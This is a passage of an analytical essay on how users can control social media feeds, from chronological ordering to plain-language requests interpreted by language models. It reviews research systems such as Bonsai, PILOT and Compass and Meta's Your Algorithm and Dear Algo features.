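One objection to the right to another feed is that a chronological feed is also one people can't adjust. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed as one that gives each followed account attention in proportion to how much it posts. If someone follows 30 friends who each post once a day and a newspaper that posts 30 times a day, the newspaper takes up half the feed. The reader can unfollow the newspaper, but can't ask for only its five best articles or filter out the friends' opinions on football.

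A chronological feed also shows nothing from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a person who wants to discover pottery has to find potters to follow. As the X experiment suggests, a recommender may have partly shaped the list of accounts that fills the feed.

In return, people get a feed they can understand. "Newest first" is a single, familiar idea that gives the same order whoever applies it, so it should easily meet Popowski and colleagues' conditions for an algorithm people can predict. The social network Mastodon orders its main feeds this way. Of 11 people interviewed for *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), eight liked this order because it was transparent. One participant missed having the most relevant posts at the top, but valued knowing that a post from a followed account would appear.

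People can also see the result of what they do. If they unfollow a newspaper, its articles stop, without their having to press anything repeatedly. This gives them control over sources, but not over subjects or tone. Bits of Freedom's *Finally, the ability to choose on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) says that Dutch users sent the group a flood of happy messages about the new option, and that some reported spending less time online. People who write to a campaign group are not typical, but the fall in use they reported matches what happened on Facebook and Instagram in 2020.

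The objection is therefore strongest for people who like what a recommender finds for them but want to correct it. Someone who wants the pottery videos without the quarrels can either turn the whole ranking off, which removes both, or leave it on and go back to skipping the quarrels.

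## Feeds that take instructions in plain language

Someone who wants the pottery videos without the quarrels could also type that request. Language models can turn the request into topics, rules or scores that a ranking system can use. Meta's Instagram, Threads and Facebook now let people type what they want to see more or less of. Researchers have built more ambitious versions and tested them with small groups of users.

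### From a sentence to a ranking

A user can type "less stressful news" without having decided exactly what they want. The phrase can mean fewer distressing stories, or the same amount of news in a calmer form. "Stressful" may refer to the subject (a war), the tone (an angry thread about parking) or the quantity (the fortieth update of the day). "News" may or may not include a friend's comment on a headline.

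*Bonsai* describes one way of processing such a request from beginning to end. The system builds feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds to its users, and it works in four stages:

1. **Planning.** A language model reads the request and proposes sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds. It also writes short instructions about what to include or limit, each with a strength, from "strongly preferred" to "never shown". The user can change all of these.
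2. **Sourcing.** The system collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours, and then looks for new ones every half hour.
3. **Curating.** A language model gives each post a score from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the instructions. The system drops posts that score 0.
4. **Ranking.** The system orders the remaining posts by relevance (the score from the previous stage), recency and popularity, in proportions that the user chooses.

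Each stage can lose part of the user's meaning. In planning, the model might turn "stressful" into "war and disasters", which would let a furious thread about parking through. In sourcing, it might pick only newspapers, leaving few calm posts to choose from. Because the model scores posts one at a time, it also has no obvious way to detect that a harmless update is the fortieth of the day.

The ranking stage can override a correct score. Bonsai combines its three measures with a weighted Borda count, a voting method in which a post earns points for its place in each ranking. In this invented example with three posts, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. The model has interpreted the request correctly and ranked the war thread last for relevance.

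| Post | Relevance | Recency | Popularity | Total, equal weights | Total, relevance counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm explanation of the budget | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Furious thread about a war | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Report on a new library | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

With equal weights, the war thread comes first because it is new and popular. Bonsai calculates popularity as likes plus three times the reposts plus twice the replies, so other people's engagement can push a post back up a feed that its owner designed to avoid it. The owner can prevent this by choosing "never show" instead of "show less often", or by giving relevance more weight, but has to know that the ranking is the problem, not the wording.

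In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) took a different approach on the same network. Their system, PILOT, uses a language model to turn a request into proposed filters and weights, and adds them only after the user accepts. The language model also labels posts by topic but never scores them. A fixed calculation ranks the posts, so the same rules applied to the same posts always give the same order, and the system can trace a post's position back to the rules that caused it.

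The system then has to turn everything the user wants into a rule, and keywords capture those wishes poorly. A filter on the word "stressful" would remove advice on making exams less stressful and keep most reports of massacres. One PILOT user asked for academic papers, and the system proposed the keyword "academic", which few papers contain. Another wanted opinion pieces and pointed out that hardly anyone labels them "opinion".

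PILOT's richest version can also match posts by topic, by comparing a rule with each post's topic labels and accepting labels that are close in meaning. One participant emptied the feed by excluding a dietary term as a keyword, and switching the same rule to topic matching brought the posts back. The system requires a closer match to exclude a post than to include one, because users can see when a rule wrongly includes a post but not when it wrongly removes one. This precaution is sensible for a request like "less stressful news", which might otherwise hide a flood warning without the user knowing.

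### What Meta's services offer

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (December 2025) announced Your Algorithm, a tool for Reels, the app's short videos. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. The tool shows an AI-written summary of the topics that influence a person's recommendations. People can type topics they want more or less of, and a change made in one part of the app applies to the others. When Instagram recommends a post because of one of these topics, it adds a label such as "From Running".

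Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the technical change behind the tool in an essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. Recommenders represent each post as a list of numbers, which works like coordinates on a map where similar posts lie close together. Nobody could read such a map, but language models can now name clusters of posts on it.

Names lose detail both when the model describes a cluster in a word or two and when the recommender matches a person's typed words to a cluster. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" and was surprised at how quickly Reels responded, but the first clip, labeled "snowboarding", showed freestyle skiing. The two sports are probably close together on the map. A skiing clip does little harm, but confusing a calm report about a hospital with a frightening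 one would defeat the purpose of the request.

A request for "less stressful news" doesn't fit this tool well, because the tool accepts topics and "stressful" isn't one. The closest users can get may be to ask for less news of every kind. Mosseri wrote in June that Instagram was working on supporting requests for moods, people and types of content.

Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, notes that users can't ask the new tool for more posts from accounts they follow. This matters because Mosseri writes in his own essay that choosing whom to follow "quietly stopped working" as a way to shape the feed. To see more from people they choose, users have to turn to separate features that don't change the mix of posts in the main feed. According to Meta's *User Control*, Facebook has a feed of updates from friends, Instagram has a tab for reels that friends have made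 or reacted to, and Threads users can build a custom feed from particular people.

Facebook introduced its version in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that people can add or remove topics or describe what they like to a chatbot, and that the changes apply to the main feed and Reels immediately. Facebook is also adding follow-up questions when people press "Interested" or "Not interested", so that they can say in their own words what they liked or disliked. This could help someone like the TikTok user who rejected #thatgirl videos but wanted to keep videos about technology jobs, and had no way to give a reason.

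Users of Threads, Meta's network for short text posts, can adjust their feeds for three days at a time. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that they do this by writing a public post beginning "Dear Algo", followed by what they want more or less of. Anyone who reposts the request gets the same adjustment. The feature suits temporary wishes, such as avoiding posts about a television series until one has caught up. Meta launched it in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

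Three days may be too short for someone who wants a lasting change. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says that the limit may change and that engaging with the requested posts "should teach the main algo" to keep showing them. A request for more podcasts can therefore have an effect beyond three days if the person engages with posts about podcasts. It's less clear how a request to see less of something could last. Someone who asks for fewer stressful news posts and gets them has fewer chances to skip such posts, so their behavior may give the algorithm no new evidence that they meant the request.

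Making requests public also limits what people will ask for. Few people would tell strangers that they want fewer videos about gambling or eating disorders, although those who want this may have the most to gain from asking. Instagram keeps the topics people type private unless they choose to share them.

Neither Instagram's announcement nor Meta's announcement of Dear Algo includes any measurement of how much a request changes a feed or how long the change lasts. The companies could measure this, since Instagram's engineers have already run an experiment that counted how often suppressed interests still turn up. Outsiders could measure it too, by adapting the cloning method that Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok and typing a request into only some of the clones.

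### How well the feeds match what people wrote

*Bonsai* checked whether its feeds matched the instructions. Seven people each judged 60 posts from two randomly chosen feeds. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant or better, 16% as not relevant, and 7% as posts the system should have excluded.

These are decent results for a prototype, but the judges compared posts with what users had written, so a feed could score perfectly and still miss what its owner meant. The 7% may also understate the problem for requests like "less stressful news", because only 15 of the 36 feeds in the study included an instruction to filter something out, and the system had less to get wrong in the others.

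In a field study in the summer of 2025, fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, built 36 feeds and used them for a median of 11 days. Besides topics, they requested particular formats for 23 feeds, such as links to research papers, kinds of sources for 16, and a language or place for 14. One participant wanted a feed of followed accounts "without any US mention". Another was pleased to see people's posts about research without their posts about politics, which isn't possible by unfollowing or muting them.

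Six of the 15 participants were not satisfied with their first feed, and either stopped using it or started another. One had asked for more posts from people nearby and for new accounts followed by people they already followed. Bonsai had no data on location and couldn't search by who follows whom, but it made suggestions anyway, without warning the participant. A text box can mislead users in a way that sliders don't, because it accepts requests the system can't carry out.

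In *Chat with the 'For You' Algorithm*, Niu, Vishnuvardhan and Punnam (2025) tested a chatbot called TKGPT with TikTok videos. Users chose five hashtags, watched ten videos and then told the chatbot what they wanted. ChatGPT turned the conversation into weighted keywords, and the weights determined which videos came next. Users who skipped three videos in a row got a notification inviting them to talk to the chatbot again.

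People mainly used TKGPT to get more relevant videos, explain their preferences and control the recommendations. They found that the new videos matched their interests better, and they felt less exploited. Participants whose understanding of the algorithm improved more also tended to feel more in control. Both measures were self-reported, so feeling in control may have made people think they understood. The algorithm they were learning about was also much simpler than TikTok's recommender. A list of weighted keywords is easy to explain, but a chatbot placed in front of TikTok's real system could give an equally clear explanation that was wrong.

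### Writing a request first or correcting the feed later

With Bonsai, people describe a feed before they see it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that this expects too much of people, because their wishes change, the recommender keeps learning from what they watch, and hardly anyone goes back to a settings page. Their browser extension, Compass, works inside YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, and prompts people for corrections while they watch.

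A user might start with the preference "see more: science facts". Compass expands this into a short list of the kinds of videos that would count. YouTube loads videos in advance, which gives the extension time to describe each one from its title, other text and three still images, and then measure how closely the description fits the preference. If the fit is borderline, Compass asks the user whether the video counts and revises the list based on the answer. It also suggests new preferences. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may offer to avoid such clips.

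Compass can't change YouTube's recommender directly, so it automates what many users already do by hand. When fewer than 6% of the videos in a 48-hour period match a preference, it searches for the topic in a background tab, then watches and likes some of the results. If that doesn't work quickly enough, it puts matching videos into the feed itself. It also removes videos that match an "avoid" preference before the user sees them. Because some of the likes come from software, YouTube's record of the user's activity becomes an even less reliable guide to what they enjoyed.

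Barua and colleagues compared Compass with a simpler version, in which people wrote their preferences on a separate page and had to press a button there to adjust the feed again. Eight people used Compass and seven used the simpler version, for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. The researchers recruited participants through personal connections, and most were aged 18 to 24.

| Average per person | Compass | Separate page |
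|---|---|---|
| Revisions to preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated watching and liking | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Share of videos matching a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Feeling of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

All five differences were statistically significant. The seven people with the separate page made only one revision in total, and one of them forgot that the tool existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". Compass users made 73 of their 92 revisions inside the feed, but they wrote most of their 80 new preferences on the settings page and only 18 from the feed. They seem to have been willing to state a preference in advance, but to have needed to see the feed to correct it.

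The study shows convincingly that people correct a feed more often when the feed asks them questions. It doesn't show how much those corrections improved the feed, because Compass did two things the simpler version didn't. It asked questions, and it kept adjusting the feed without being told to, including by inserting 107 videos directly. The matching videos were already common in the first sessions and didn't become much more common later, which suggests that the automatic adjustments were responsible for most of the improvement. A third group with the adjustments but no questions would have separated the two effects.

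Compass had no significant effect on how much unwanted material people saw or how long they watched it. Both versions filtered such videos out, so comparing them gives little evidence of whether the filter worked. The comparison also leaves open whether answering questions in the feed is any better than writing a rule once for someone who wants less stressful news.

Goyal and colleagues let people combine both approaches. Ten participants, most of whom worked or studied in science or technology, each tried three versions of PILOT in a session of about 75 minutes:

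- The basic version had buttons on each post for preferring it or showing it rarely.
- The middle version added keyword and author filters, typed requests, and a list of the user's preferences that they could edit.
- The full version added topic matching, weights, explanations, a history, and labels inside each post that users could click to say which part they meant.

The buttons repeatedly recorded participants' judgements but not their reasons. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Clickable labels helped participants express their reasons more than typing did. For a post about both Elon Musk and podcasts, one participant could ask for less of one and more of the other without thinking of a word for either.

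Nobody settled on a single kind of control. Six people used the broad controls to describe what they wanted in general, then used the buttons on posts to refine the results. Someone who wanted "less stressful news", for example, would type that request once, read for a while, and then click the label "war" on the posts that still appeared.

Four of the ten participants found a version with fewer controls more demanding than one with more, because they had to keep guessing what had gone wrong. But five felt that the full version interfered with reading, while one felt this about the basic version. The ratings also depended on the order of use. Everyone tried the basic version first, and in each half of the group most people preferred whichever of the other two they tried next. In such a small group, this makes it hard to say which version is better.

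### Are stated wishes a better guide than behaviour?

People who design these systems usually argue that engagement reveals impulses, while a written request reveals what someone wants on reflection. The experiments with Twitter users and with music listeners provide fairly good evidence for the claim about engagement. The claim about written requests depends on whether people know what they want, write it down, and still want it when it arrives.

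People often can't put a preference into words. One *Bonsai* user tried to describe their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Another wanted to get rid of posts that recommend a tool without quite advertising it, but couldn't define them. Several wanted to point at examples instead. Six of PILOT's ten participants wanted more variety or balance, which they couldn't ask for with any of its controls, and one wanted about a tenth of the feed to ignore their preferences. Naming more topics doesn't satisfy these wishes, because they are about the feed as a whole.

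Some people can describe what they want but don't like to. One Bonsai user wanted fewer posts about a conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when the people living through it had no such choice. Another said that writing rules for an echo chamber felt bad, although they knew their ordinary feed was one too. A person who asks for "less stressful news" may be vague to avoid this discomfort, in which case a chatbot that asks them to name specific conflicts will not get a more honest answer.

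Many people also write very little. Only four of PILOT's ten participants typed a request in the full version, even though all ten had volunteered for a paid session about controlling feeds. Nine used the buttons on posts. One preferred adjusting a number to describing a preference, because "coming up with a word feels like a lot more pressure". Five of the ten thought that this kind of work conflicted with their reasons for opening a feed. Others said it depended on the subject, and one would put in a lot of effort for research papers but little for travel or food. A service that relied on written requests alone would get almost all its information about preferences from a few enthusiasts.

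The Compass results are a rough test of whether people ignore what they asked for. Videos matching Compass users' "see more" preferences made up 49% of what they saw and 59% of their watch time, so on average they watched these videos for longer than the rest. In the other group the two shares were nearly equal. This suggests that people did want what they had requested, at least for two and a half hours spread over ten days. But many of the preferences were for treats, such as a favourite comedy series or the Champions League, which people want both on impulse and on reflection. Requests for worthier material, such as local politics, would be a harder test.

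One Bonsai user put effort into writing a request to recreate the feed of accounts they followed, then noticed that they mostly responded to posts from those accounts anyway. They concluded that the request was unnecessary and went back to the original feed.

A feed that follows written requests also lets people stop managing their behaviour, even if the requests are inaccurate. One Bonsai user said they could now like and reply to posts without worrying about spoiling their feed. Others were glad that following a colleague out of politeness no longer filled the feed with that colleague's posts. This benefit disappears if the service keeps learning from likes in the background, as Threads does when it uses responses to requested posts to train its main algorithm. Someone who asks for less stressful news and then argues under a stressful post would again have to wonder whether the feed will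 follow the request or the behaviour.

Requests seem most useful for establishing what someone wants when their behaviour is ambiguous, as when they watch every gambling video but want to stop. Behaviour seems more useful for filling in details that people don't bother to write or can't describe. Several Bonsai users wanted this sort of combination. It is harder when the two conflict for months, because the service then has to choose which to follow or ask the user again.

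### Preferences that stay in memory

Requests that last longer than three days have to be stored, and they accumulate. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the later work of cleaning up rules that no longer match what a person wants. One of their participants expected to spoil the feed by pressing buttons too freely, and to visit the list of preferences every couple of days "just to fix that". Another started by tidying the entries the system had already made, thinking that new ones would only add to the confusion. Seven participants expected to use the buttons constantly but open the list only every week or two.

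People could read the list without being able to predict its effects. One participant could see every entry but couldn't tell how a new one would interact with the others. In the middle version, which showed the rules but not what they did, six of the ten trusted the system's interpretation, compared with nine for the full version. While reading, participants had little interest in numbers on individual posts, but they liked summaries of the whole list's effects, such as how much of the available material it hid. One learned from such figures that a filter matched nothing, then added several more to make up for it.

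Three participants knew what was wrong and how to fix it, but left it alone. One of them had marked the wrong post "rarely show". When the post they had meant to reject came back, they said they would give the system about two more chances before they stopped trying.

Chatbot assistants that keep notes about a person between conversations raise the same problem more broadly. Goyal and colleagues expect such agents to take over some of the work of choosing what people see. They recommend that users be able to inspect and edit an agent's memory, and that the memory match what the agent uses in ranking. The match is the hardest part to check, because someone could delete the note "prefers calm news" and find that the assistant still avoids upsetting stories, having inferred the same preference from other notes or earlier conversations.

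The recommendation is reasonable, but it is based on ten people editing a feed's preferences for about an hour. Their task was also easier than editing an assistant's memory would be. They usually noticed mistakes by reading the feed, where a wrong entry soon produced too many posts about food or politics. An assistant may use a note only occasionally, in a single answer with nothing to compare it to, so a mistaken note could go unnoticed for a long time.
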